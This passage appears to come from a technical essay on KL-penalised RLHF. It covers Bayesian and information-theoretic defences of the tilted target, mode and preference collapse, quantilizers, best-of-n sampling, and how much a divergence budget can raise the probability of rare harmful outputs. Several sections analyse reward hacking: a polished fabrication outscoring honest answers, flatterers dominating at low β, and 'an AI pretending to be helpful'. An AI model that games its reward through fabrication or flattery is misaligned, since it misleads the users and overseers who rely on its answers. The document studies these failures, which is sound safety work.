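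Whether collapse onto a single best response is bad depends on what the model is for. Korbak and colleagues hold that nobody would want a model to write only its best response, even if the reward were perfect. In a footnote they concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best output, but they argue for keeping the whole distribution even then. The probabilities of larger models are often well calibrated, so developers can see when a model is unsure. The single most likely output is also often poor, so methods that compare several sampled answers tend to do better.

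Neither reason quite fits the tilted target. Tilting changes the probabilities, so a well-calibrated base model may not stay well calibrated. A language model's most likely output also isn't its highest-reward output, so the poor quality of the most likely output is no argument against aiming for the highest reward. When the reward is perfect and the user wants one good answer, the penalty only lowers the average utility. Removing D, the polished fabrication, from the four-response example makes the reward perfect. Always writing C then has an average true utility of 2, while the tilted target at β = 1 gives A a probability of 40%, B 39% and C 21%, for an average of 0.81.

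If variety matters, designers can put it in the reward. When a user wants ten names for a shop, designers can score the list as a whole, or score each name lower the more it resembles the earlier ones. The best policy for such a reward produces varied names without a KL penalty. On this view, staying close to web text is a substitute for qualities like variety, and is useful until designers put those qualities in the reward.

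The usual defence of the shortcut is that nobody will be able to write down everything a complete reward would have to cover. Ordinary human text already reflects much knowledge and many shared values, so the reward only has to correct that text and be accurate about text like it. This is a sensible reason to stay near the base model when the reward is doubtful, but it doesn't favour the exponential formula in particular, since many other rules would also keep the policy nearby.

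### A prior over what?

In statistics, a prior describes uncertainty about a fact. A doctor may think a patient has a 2% chance of having some disease, and a test result changes that figure by giving evidence about whether the patient has it. A prompt has no "true response" to be uncertain about. When the base model gives the bland answer, A, a probability of 0.70, this reflects how often people write bland answers, not a 70% chance that A should be given.

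The Bayesian reading therefore needs a different question. A natural one is what a response from the base model probably looks like, given some fact about it, such as that a rater approved it. The base model's probabilities are the correct prior for this question, and Bayes' theorem gives the answer as a distribution over responses. Sampling from that distribution makes sense for a designer who wants typical human text that meets a standard, but less sense for one who wants the best response available.

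### Rewards as log-likelihoods

For exp(r/β) to be a likelihood, it has to be proportional to the probability of some observation given the response. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward, as described earlier, puts the values of exp(r/β) between 0 and 1, but it doesn't identify an event that has those probabilities.

Rewards learned from comparisons come close to supplying one. Ziegler and colleagues fitted theirs so that a rater's chance of choosing a response is proportional to exp(r). The chance that y beats a rival with reward R is then

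exp(r(y)) / ( exp(r(y)) + exp(R) ).

Suppose the base model writes a response and a rater prefers it to a separate copy of B. The fourth column below shows the exact posterior.

| Response | π0 | Chance of beating B | Share, given a win over B | Share under the tilted target, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 26.9% | 53.8% | 32.6% |
| B | 0.250 | 50.0% | 35.7% | 31.7% |
| C | 0.049 | 73.1% | 10.2% | 16.9% |
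| D | 0.001 | 99.3% | 0.3% | 18.8% |

A win against an ordinary rival favours D over A by a factor of at most 3.7, because A's chance of winning is 26.9% and D's can't exceed 100%. The tilted target favours D by a factor of 403. To get the tilted target from comparisons, the rival's reward must be so high that every response almost always loses, because only then is the chance of winning nearly proportional to exp(r). At β = 0.1, the response would have to beat such a rival in each of ten independent trials.

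Ziegler and colleagues divided their reward by its standard deviation before applying β, so one unit of reward no longer corresponds to a fixed change in the odds of a rater's choice.

In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest asking people how likely an output is to have some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of their estimate as the reward. If that isn't possible, they recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits how far the update can go. With log-probability rewards and β = 1, no response can become more than 1/p times as likely as before, where p is the average estimate over the base model's responses. For example, if people rate those responses 30% likely to be acceptable on average, even a fabrication that completely fools them becomes only 3.3 times as likely.

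### What fixes β

Bayes' theorem has no adjustable exponent, so if r is a log-likelihood, β must be 1. A β of 0.1 raises the likelihood to the tenth power, which would be right if ten independent observers had each reported the same thing about the response. A reward model provides only one such report, so this counts the same evidence ten times. Hubinger and colleagues describe the strength of the penalty as the strength of the update, with no penalty corresponding to evidence that the model treats as absolute truth. This description of β is accurate, but it doesn't justify any particular value.

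Korbak and colleagues don't claim to have one either. They acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, which include β. Developers have often chosen β by working backwards from a target divergence. With Ziegler and colleagues' controller, for instance, the target determined the weight of the evidence. This is natural for someone with a KL budget, but it reverses the order of a Bayesian calculation, in which the divergence follows from the weight of the evidence.

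A single β also gives every reward score the same weight. A reward model is usually more reliable on responses like those that raters have judged than on unfamiliar ones, so a Bayesian would give less weight to its scores on the unfamiliar ones. Designers can do this by building the uncertainty into the reward, but then they have to estimate that uncertainty for each response.

Korbak and colleagues mention another gap. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the average reward during RLHF training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π0), and the Bayesian account doesn't yet explain why. The tilted target goes some way towards an explanation. If the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting moves the curve up by σ²/β without changing its width, and the divergence is σ²/(2β²). The gain in reward is then

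σ · √( 2 · KL(π\*‖π0) ).

But this calculation compares the targets for different values of β, whereas the experiments followed single training runs, so it explains the runs only if a half-trained policy resembles a more weakly tilted one. The calculation also uses only the exponential form, so it doesn't depend on regarding rewards as evidence.

### Conditioning on a requirement

The Bayesian reading is exact when the requirement is a plain yes or no. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never use a curse word and is otherwise free to behave as before. Let b(y) be 1 if a response meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The target is

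π\*(y) = π0(y) · b(y) / p,

where p is the probability that a response from the base model meets the requirement. (The paper sets b to 1 for responses that contain a curse and 0 for the rest. Taken literally, that defines a model that always curses. The text around the formula makes clear that they meant the reverse.)

Here the evidence is the event "this response contains no curse", which has probability 0 or 1 given the response. The target doesn't depend on β, because raising 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged. This target is the policy described earlier, the one closest to the base model among those that always succeed.

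Ordinary training on a yes-or-no reward only approximates conditioning the base model on success. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the tilted target multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which never eliminates failures entirely. If the base model succeeds 30% of the time, the target succeeds 53.8% of the time at β = 1 and 99.99% at β = 0.1. The target approaches conditioning as β goes to zero, so a designer who trusts the requirement should want a small β, contrary to the usual advice that a larger one is safer.

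An imperfect check can justify a β above zero, and even determine its value. Suppose that an answer which passes a program's check is right 95% of the time, and one that fails is right 5% of the time. Weighting each answer by its chance of being right multiplies the odds of a passing answer by 0.95/0.05, or 19. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the tilted target multiplies those odds by exp(1/β), which equals 19 when β is about 0.34. This assumes that the check is equally reliable for every answer, which is unlikely. Tang and Munos used β = 0.001 for competition mathematics. Justifying that value in this way, with a reward of 1 or 0, would require a check that is wrong only about once in 10^434 answers.

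Conditioning also treats graded rewards differently from tilting. In the four-response example, 5% of the base model's responses have a reward of at least 2. Conditioning on that threshold therefore gives a policy that is −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats, from the base model. A tilted target at the same distance has a β of about 0.78.

| Policy 3.0 nats from the base model | C | D | Average reward | Average true utility |
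|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on a reward of at least 2 | 98% | 2% | 2.08 | 1.88 |
| Tilted target, β ≈ 0.78 | 14% | 50% | 3.50 | −1.53 |

Conditioning makes C and D each 20 times as likely, while the tilt makes D 503 times as likely. The tilted policy therefore necessarily has a higher average reward, but its true utility is far lower. The comparison slightly favors conditioning because the threshold happens to be a good one. If it were raised to 3, only D would qualify. A designer who replaces β with a threshold still has to choose the threshold's value.

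Hubinger and colleagues discuss a variant called a decision transformer, a model that predicts the reward of an output before writing it. A user can then ask for a particular reward instead of the highest possible one. In the example, asking for a reward of exactly 2 would always produce C. They warn that a careless user could also ask for a reward far above any in the training data, which they consider more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

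### Whether a conditional is safer

It matters a good deal to Hubinger and colleagues that the target is a conditional of the base model and not just a nearby distribution. They think a model that only predicts what text would appear under some condition may be safer than one that pursues its own goals. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces such a predictor rather than turning the base model into some kind of agent. They argue that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make this hypothesis true if Korbak and colleagues' result holds in practice.

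The derivation is not enough to support the hypothesis, because it describes the probabilities of responses to the training prompts, and the hypothesis concerns how the network produces those responses. Two networks could match the tilted target equally well on every training prompt and behave differently on a new prompt, because one computes what a writer would say and the other computes what will earn approval.

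Even a perfect predictor may predict the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues point out that rewarding images with a cat in the frame corresponds to a clear condition, but rewarding images that people find beautiful doesn't. The model might learn that the world is more beautiful than its training data suggested, that the rater has particular tastes, or that somebody wants the rater's approval. Likewise, training for helpfulness is consistent with both "a very helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful".

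A low β can make the second kind of reading more likely. Suppose that sincere authors wrote 90% of the texts that the base model imitates on some topic and flatterers wrote the other 10%. A rater approves a sincere text half the time and a flattering one always. If the reward is the logarithm of the approval probability, flatterers account for 18% of the tilted target at β = 1 and 78% at β = 0.2. Setting β to 0.2 has the same effect as counting each approval five times, so the update favours the authors who fit the reward best, even if they aim only at the reward.

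Another, more relaxed view is that nearly any method will do if it raises the reward while keeping the policy from changing too fast, at least while developers optimise only a modest amount. On this view, the penalty gives the policy time to keep exploring and lets the reward model keep up with what the policy writes. As some support, Hubinger and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, who found that an explicit KL penalty obtained more reward at a given divergence than stopping early did, but no more of the "true" reward they used as a standard. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the choice between explicit and implicit control may not matter much. They add that the finding is only partly relevant to their hypothesis, which is about how a model generalises and not how much reward it collects. However, the difference in reward at a given divergence does imply that the two methods learned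 different policies.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the model is for. For a system that answers questions from human knowledge, a conditional distribution of human text is a reasonable goal in itself. An agent that books flights or repairs software should usually take the best action rather than a typical one, and text prediction mainly provides a competent starting point. Staying near the base model is then useful only insofar as it prevents mistakes.

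### Updating by minimum relative entropy

The exponential formula has an older defence that doesn't need rewards to be likelihoods. Shore and Johnson (1980), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy and the Principle of Minimum Cross-Entropy*, asked how someone with a prior p should respond to new information about averages, such as "the average of f is c". Many distributions have that average. They required a rule for choosing among them to satisfy four axioms:

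- The rule gives a single answer.
- The answer doesn't depend on the coordinates that describe the possibilities.
- Separate facts about two independent systems lead to the same result whether one handles the systems separately or together.
- Facts about one group of possibilities lead to the same probabilities within that group whether one works with the group alone or with the whole set.

They proved that any such rule picks the distribution with the lowest KL(q‖p) among those that fit the information. When p is the base model and the information is that the average reward is c, that distribution is the tilted target.

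The third axiom is much of the reason the tilt is exponential. Suppose a response has two unrelated parts, each with its own requirement on average reward. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the tilt keeps the two parts independent. Under the opposite penalty, KL(π0‖q), the two rewards appear as a sum in a denominator, so the update makes the parts depend on each other even though neither requirement relates them.

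In this approach, c also determines β. If the average reward in the four-response example has to be 1, then β is about 1.32 and D has a probability of 6.1%. Conditioning on a yes-or-no requirement is the special case in which the information is that the requirement holds with probability 1.

The difficulty is that Shore and Johnson's rule is for someone who has received information that the average reward is c and wants to change their beliefs as little as that information allows. A designer has instead decided to make the average reward c, and nothing obliges someone choosing behaviour to follow a rule for revising beliefs. Choosing c is also at least as hard as choosing β. The axioms do give a designer good grounds for the exponential shape if the aim is to reach a given average reward and change nothing else without cause.

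### Information as a cost

Ortega and Braun derive the formula from limited resources in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013). A decision-maker starts with default behaviour p and a utility for each option. Changing the behaviour from p to q takes effort, which they assume is proportional to KL(q‖p). Maximising expected utility minus β KL(q‖p) gives the tilted target, where β is the utility subtracted per nat of information.

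This is a theory of bounded rationality, meaning sensible choice by someone who can't consider every option. The reward is a utility and doesn't have to be the logarithm of anything. β reflects how limited the decision-maker is, so one with plenty of time should have a smaller β.

Treating divergence as a measure of computational work fits search better than fine-tuning. Best-of-N sampling takes more computation the further it moves from the base model, because it has to draw more responses. After fine-tuning, the network does the same amount of computation per token whether it is 1 nat or 100 nats from the base model. The work was done during training, and developers don't usually choose β to reduce that work. Even for search, the divergence can be a poor measure of the work. In the four-response example, the tilted target at β = 1 is only 1.02 nats from the base model, but the exact filter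 described earlier needs 188 draws on average to produce one sample from the target.

Designers worry about the risk of harm, which Ortega and Braun's argument doesn't address. Someone could reinterpret β as a weight on risk, but they would then have to show that risk grows in proportion to KL divergence, which is a separate claim.

### Whether the target preserves variety

Each of these defences leads to the same formula, so each inherits its effect on variety. Korbak and colleagues say that the penalty explains why fine-tuned models keep the base model's fluency and diversity. To test this, extend the log-odds formula used earlier for D and A to any two responses, a and b:

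log( π\*(a)/π\*(b) ) = log( π0(a)/π0(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β.

The log-odds between two responses shift by their difference in reward divided by β, so equally rewarded responses keep the base model's imbalance. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the base model produces one 20% of the time and the other 0.2% of the time. The first stays 100 times as likely as the second at every β. Since wrong answers become rarer, the trained model almost always produces the first solution.

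If the rewards differ, even slightly, a small β magnifies the difference.

| Difference in reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.72 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.72 | 22,026 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 148 | 5 × 10^21 |

Each entry is the factor by which the odds change. With Ziegler and colleagues' β of 0.1 and their reward scaling, a reward difference of half a standard deviation makes one of two equally common summaries 148 times as likely as the other. Two people might easily disagree about which summary was better.

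Depending on β, a KL penalty can leave a policy more varied than the base model or much less varied. One measure of variety is the exponential of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely responses that would be just as unpredictable. In the four-response example, this number is 2.1 for the base model, while for the target it is 2.7 at β = 2, 3.8 at β = 1 and 1.2 at β = 0.5. As β falls, the tilt first evens out the probabilities, because the base model's most likely response has the lowest reward, and then concentrates them on D.

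### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a model settles on one kind of good answer and stops producing the others. Hubinger and colleagues regard it as a systematic way in which fine-tuned models depart from the posterior that Korbak and colleagues describe, and they attribute it to the direction of the divergence. Pretraining penalises a model for failing to cover what people write, so the model spreads its probability widely, including onto things no person would say. Training on approval penalises the model for writing what people wouldn't approve of, but doesn't require it to write everything they would approve of. Hubinger and colleagues add that some collapse might even be an advantage in a model meant to predict people.

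*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, ICLR 2026) argues that the collapse is often in the target itself. When β is low, or when all correct answers earn equal rewards and the base model strongly favours one kind, the tilted target already has nearly all its probability on one kind of answer, so even a perfect optimiser would collapse. Reversing the penalty doesn't help when rewards are equal, because the optimum under KL(π0‖q), derived earlier, also keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers.

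Their remedy is to choose a better target and work back to the reward that produces it. Set a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses that reach it, take the one with the highest base probability as an anchor, z. Then replace the reward of every response y above the threshold with

r(z) + β · ( log π0(z) − log π0(y) ).

Substituting this into the tilt formula cancels π0(y) and leaves π0(z) · exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good response. The target therefore makes all good responses equally likely, however rare they were under the base model.

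GX-Chen and colleagues tried this with a language model that had to answer 1 or 2. Ordinary training settled on one of the numbers. They also tried it on open-ended creative questions and on models that generate candidate drug molecules. They report gains in both quality and variety without a separate reward for diversity, and the change worked with either direction of the KL penalty.

How well the method works depends on the threshold and the reward. With a threshold of 1 in the four-response example, B, C and D all qualify and B is the anchor. At β = 1, the new target gives B, C and D a probability of 24.8% each and A 25.6%. D's probability rises from 18.8% to 24.8%, and average true utility falls from −0.10 to −0.25. The low probability the base model gave D was useful information, and equalising the qualifying responses discards it. This loss matters less for answers that a program can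 verify, because a high reward is then much stronger evidence of quality.

### Preference collapse

The same arithmetic has a different meaning when people simply disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the result preference collapse, in which a model virtually ignores minority views.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer response a and 40% prefer b. A reward model fitted to their choices in the usual way learns a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the base model writes the two equally often, the tilted target at β = 1 writes a 60% of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1 it writes a 98.3% of the time. If the base model instead writes b nine times as often as a, the target at β = 1 writes a only 14.3% of the time, even though most raters prefer it. In general, the target matches the raters' preferences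 only if β is 1 and the base model writes both responses equally often.

Xiao and colleagues looked for a regulariser that would always reproduce the raters' preferences. They solved a differential equation and got −log π(y), which is added to the reward. The objective becomes E[r(y) − log π(y)], and its optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)), which doesn't involve the base model. This is the KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform distribution in place of π0.

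A uniform distribution is a serious problem for text because it gives some probability to every string, and meaningless strings vastly outnumber sentences. Xiao and colleagues developed a conditional version for natural language, which keeps the policy to ordinary text and matches preferences within it. They report that, by their own measure, it came 29% to 41% closer to people's preferences than standard RLHF on OPT and Llama models. This version uses the base model again, but only to determine which strings count as language, and no longer to influence which answer the policy gives.

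Matching preferences is a good aim for some prompts and a bad one for others. When people disagree about the best ending for a story, a model that offers each ending in proportion to its support treats them fairly. But if 40% of raters prefer a confident falsehood about a medicine, designers should not want the model to give it in 40% of its answers.

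## What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

Designers who reject the tilted target as an ideal might still want the penalty as a safety measure. They care about how badly a policy can behave when KL(π‖π0) is at most b nats, regardless of the reward or how training found the policy. Results about this limit also apply to a penalty, because each β has a matching b.

### How likely a rare event can become

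Take any set of responses, such as all those that reveal somebody's password, and call it the event. Let p be its probability under the base model and a its probability under the policy. The divergence splits exactly into three parts:

KL(π‖π0) = kl(a, p) + a · KL(inside) + (1 − a) · KL(outside),

where kl(a, p) = a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log( (1 − a)/(1 − p) ).

"Inside" compares how the two models choose among responses in the event, and "outside" does the same for the rest. Neither part can be negative, so kl(a, p) is at most b. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which merging outcomes (here into "event" and "no event") never increases a KL divergence.

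The largest *a* that satisfies the inequality is the highest probability the event can reach. A policy reaches it by multiplying the base model's probability of every output in the event by one factor and of every other output by another, so a limit on KL divergence alone can't guarantee a lower maximum.

| Base probability | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 35.7% | 100% |
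| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.68% | 5.9% | 52% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.47% | 4.3% | 39% |

Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of 10 nats for positive sentiment. At that divergence, a behaviour that appears in one in a million of the base model's responses could appear in most of the policy's. Even at 0.1 nats, it could appear in 12,000 responses per million.

Making the event rarer under the base model helps little, because only the logarithm of p matters. A budget of 1 nat guarantees that the event stays below 1% only if its base probability is about 10^-46 or less. Shrinking the budget works better. If p is one in a million, a budget of 0.082 nats keeps the event below 1%.

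In the four-response example, no policy within 1.020 nats of the base model can give D, the polished fabrication, a probability above 22.5%. The tilted target at β = 1 is exactly that far away and gives D 18.8%, fairly close to the worst case. The increase in D's probability accounts for 0.82 of the 1.02 nats.

The same limit covers many prompts at once if b is the average divergence over prompts and p is the event's average probability under the base model. It then applies only to users whose prompts follow the same distribution. A developer also has to know p. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, they would have to check about three million base-model responses and find no case of the event. The event's probability under the trusted policy may also differ from p.

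### Impossible and nearly impossible events

If p is zero, any finite limit on KL divergence requires a to be zero too. Cohen and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer KL to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward. That is the wrong result if the designers added the limit because they didn't trust the reward.

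The guarantee matters little for an ordinary language model, which gives every string some probability. Suppose the base model gives each token of a particular 200-token string a probability of one in 50,000. The whole string then has a probability of about 10^-940, so in practice the base model would never write it. A policy limited to 10 nats of KL divergence from the base model can write it about once in every 216 responses.

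Developers could restore probabilities of exactly zero by forbidding certain tokens, but this would block little harmful text, because harmful text mostly uses the same words as harmless text.

### Averages and single responses

A limit on KL divergence restricts only the average logarithm of the density ratio, π(y)/π0(y), so two policies with the same KL divergence from the base model can have very different ratios. For example, a policy that keeps only the 37% of the base model's responses with the highest reward is 1 nat from the base model, and its ratio is 2.7 for every response it can produce. A policy that raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 9.5% and makes everything else slightly rarer is also 1 nat away, but its ratio is about 95,000 inside the event and 0.9 outside.

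A limit M on the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the base model's, for every output, would be much stronger than a limit on KL divergence. Every event's probability could then be at most M times its probability under the base model, and the average of any non-negative quantity could be at most M times its average under the base model.

A family of divergences connects the two kinds of limit. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

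Dα(π‖π0) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[ (π(y)/π0(y))^(α−1) ],

with the average taken under the policy. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, set out, it never decreases as α rises. It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α grows without limit. A higher order gives more weight to responses with large ratios, including those that are still rare under the policy and so barely affect the KL divergence.

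The data-processing inequality holds for every divergence in the family, so each order gives its own limit on an event's probability. For an event with a base probability of one in a million, these are the highest probabilities that different divergence limits allow.

| Quantity held to the budget | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 15% |
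| Log of the largest ratio | 0.00011% | 0.00027% | 2.2% |

In the four-response example, the tilted target at β = 1 is 1.02 nats from the base model by KL divergence, 3.60 by the order-2 divergence and 5.24 by the log of the largest probability ratio. A developer who measured only the KL divergence would know little about the other two. Whether to penalise a higher-order divergence instead depends on what kind of errors the reward makes.

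### Rewards with a limited range

The tilted target does have a limited ratio to the base model if the rewards have a limited range. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest reward. The ratio for a response is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and Z is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. The ratio is therefore at most exp(R/β). The KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm under the tilted target, so it is at most R/β.

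With R = 6 and β = 1, as in the example, these limits are 403 for the ratio and 6 nats for the KL divergence, while the true values are 188 and 1.02 nats. The limits quickly become useless as β falls. With Ziegler and colleagues' β of 0.1 and rewards that span only four standard deviations, the limit on the ratio is exp(40), or about 2 × 10^17. Clipping extreme rewards therefore gives a meaningful guarantee only if β is not much smaller than the range of the clipped rewards.

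Imperfect training can also break the limit on the ratio, which is guaranteed only for the exact target. For example, at β = 0.1, a policy whose objective is 0.01 below the maximum is 0.1 nats from the target. By the first table, it could then give a probability of 1.2% to a response that has a probability of one in a million under the target. The KL limit still holds as long as the policy scores at least as well as the base model on the penalised objective, because the earlier limit of gain divided by β then applies and the gain can't exceed R.

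### Keeping the best fraction

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Taylor proposed a policy that controls the ratio directly. A quantilizer ranks the base model's responses by reward, keeps the top responses that together make up a fraction f of the base model's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. It is the base model at f = 1 and becomes a pure maximiser as f approaches zero.

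A quantilizer that samples from the best fraction f of the base distribution makes no response more than 1/f times as likely, so any harm measured on a non-negative scale can rise by at most that factor on average. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the factor as 10 for the best tenth and 100 for the best hundredth. The base distribution might be actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. If people almost never try to lower cancer deaths by spreading some other fatal disease, a quantilizer will rarely try it either, even when a flawed reward ranks that plan first.

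The quantilizer gets the highest average reward possible under a limit on the largest ratio, just as the tilted target does under a limit on KL divergence. If no response may become more than 1/f times as likely, we get the quantilizer by raising the probability of the best response to its limit, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to one.

In the four-response example, C and D make up only 5% of the base distribution, so the best tenth also includes a fifth of B. The quantilizer gives B 50%, C 49% and D 1%. A quantilizer's KL divergence is at most log(1/f), which is 2.30 nats in this example, and it reaches that limit when the cutoff falls between two responses. Here the cutoff falls within B, so B becomes only twice as likely and the divergence is 1.50 nats.

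So the quantilizer is further from the base model than the tilted target at β = 1, which is 1.02 nats away, yet it gives D a probability of 1% instead of 18.8%. The example is designed to show this. As in the earlier comparison with conditioning on a threshold, the exponential formula magnifies D's extreme reward, whereas a quantilizer uses only the ranking. If D were worth its reward of 6, the tilted target would have a higher average true utility than the quantilizer, 1.78 compared with 1.54.

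Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of true utility. If true utility is the reward plus a hidden part that is never positive and averages at least −k under the base distribution, then the quantilizer's average true utility is at least its average reward minus k/f. In the example, the hidden part is −10 for D and zero for the rest, so k is 0.01. This gives a lower bound of 1.54 − 0.10 = 1.44, which is also the actual value. Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better worst case under these assumptions, if f is chosen well.

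The guarantee is weaker when the reward misses benefits as well as costs. If the hidden part can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − f)c/f, or 9c for the best tenth. For example, the base model's replies about medicines might usually include a warning that the reward ignores, and the highest-scoring tenth could be the replies without one. Carey shows that only plain imitation keeps any guarantee if the hidden part has no limit in either direction.

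Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, these quantilizers had better true scores than agents trained to maximise the flawed reward. They clearly outperformed plain imitation only in making a one-legged robot hop, with f = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from.

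### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, described earlier, is closely related to the quantilizer, and developers already use it. It can return a response only if that response is among the n draws from the base model. The chance of drawing a given response at least once is at most n times its base probability, so the density ratio is at most n.

Its KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Give each response a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its reward, and assume for the moment that no two draws tie. Under the base model u is uniform. The highest of n draws has density n · u^(n−1), and the average of log u under that density is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

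log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper limit on the divergence, although many papers have treated it as exact. Each real response has a nonzero probability, so it covers a range of percentiles, and merging those percentiles into one response can only reduce the divergence.

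The gap between the formula and the true divergence can be very large. In one of their examples, a model has two equally likely outputs with rewards of 0 and 1. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. If the base model gives no response a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore accurate for long texts, where every response is very unlikely, but can be badly wrong for one-word answers. Graphs that use it to compare best-of-n with fine-tuning may make best-of-n look further from the base model than it is.

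| Policy in the four-response example | KL, nats | Largest ratio | D | Average reward | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted target, β = 1 | 1.02 | 188 | 18.8% | 1.78 | −0.10 |
| Best tenth | 1.50 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| Best of 10 | 1.22 | 9.96 | 1.0% | 1.41 | 1.31 |

Zhang and colleagues give a matching limit for the Rényi divergences of best-of-n, which approaches log n as the order rises. The KL divergence of a best-of-n policy therefore constrains its largest ratio much more tightly than it does for policies in general. A long-text best-of-n policy at 10 nats has n of about 60,000 and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 5.8%, compared with 76% for an arbitrary policy at the same KL divergence. It also has to generate 60,000 responses for every one it returns, and the computation required usually stops developers long before that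 point, whereas fine-tuning has no such practical limit.

### How much reward a given divergence allows

A KL budget also limits how far averages can move. For a weak tilt, the gain in average reward is approximately v/β, where v is the variance of the reward under the base model. Combined with the earlier estimate of the divergence, v/(2β²), this extends the square-root relation from bell-curve rewards to others:

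gain ≈ √( 2 · v · KL(π\*‖π0) ).

The tilted target has the highest expected reward of any policy within the same KL divergence from the base model. Close to the base model, doubling the gain in expected reward takes about four times the divergence.

To get a limit that holds at any distance, apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the reward multiplied by a positive number t. The reward is called sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with some standard deviation σ. For such a reward the formula gives

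gain ≤ KL(π‖π0)/t + t · σ²/2.

Minimizing the right-hand side over t gives σ · √(2 · KL(π‖π0)). Zhang and colleagues quote the corresponding result for choosing among random quantities, with mutual information in place of the KL divergence.

The argument applies to any quantity, not only the reward. A harm score between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, so its average can rise by at most √(KL/2), whatever the policy was trained to do. For a budget of 0.1 nats, this limit is 0.22. From 2 nats upwards, it is at least 1, which is no restriction on a score between 0 and 1. When tails are heavier, there may be no limit, which is why Kwa and colleagues assume that errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility when they conclude that controlling the divergence is enough.

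In the four-response example at β = 1, the approximate law predicts a gain of 0.85, but the actual gain is 1.43 because D again makes the approximation inaccurate. The sub-Gaussian limit still holds, but σ may have to be as large as half the range, which is 3. The limit is then 4.28.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the square-root pattern held for much of training, and that models of different sizes trained against the same reward model followed roughly parallel lines. They explain the square root with a series expansion. For a small change in the policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change. The reward grows in proportion to the change, because the starting model had not been optimised for reward, so the reward grows with the square root of the divergence. The expansion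 doesn't predict the slope, but the tilt predicts a slope of √(2v), which researchers could check by measuring the variance of the reward on the starting model's responses.

The divergences in these runs were typically below 100 nats but not always small, so it is surprising that a small-change argument works. The length of the responses may explain it. If the reward is roughly a sum of contributions from many tokens and the policy changes each token choice slightly, both the gain and the divergence grow in proportion to length. The square-root relation then holds for the whole response even when the total divergence is large.

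The penalty probably did not produce the pattern. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, so even a divergence of 100 nats would have reduced the objective by only 0.1. A reward difference of that size means that people prefer the better response about 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues say the penalty may have been unnecessary. They also speculate that the straight line is an upper limit on the reward at each divergence. The sub-Gaussian argument supports this for rewards that meet its assumption, but D is a counterexample to the general claim.

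A reward that follows this line is not evidence that the ratio is safe. Bai and colleagues note that earlier experiments on keeping the best k of N samples show a similar relation, with a divergence of log(N/k), the same as for a quantilizer with f = k/N. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best tenth gains 1.75 standard deviations and the best of 10 gains 1.54, while the line predicts 2.15 and 1.67. The match improves with stronger selection. The tilted target follows the line exactly, but its ratio has no upper limit for such rewards. A graph of reward against divergence could therefore look much the same for these three policies, although they offer very different protection against rare disasters.

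### Budgets per token and per response

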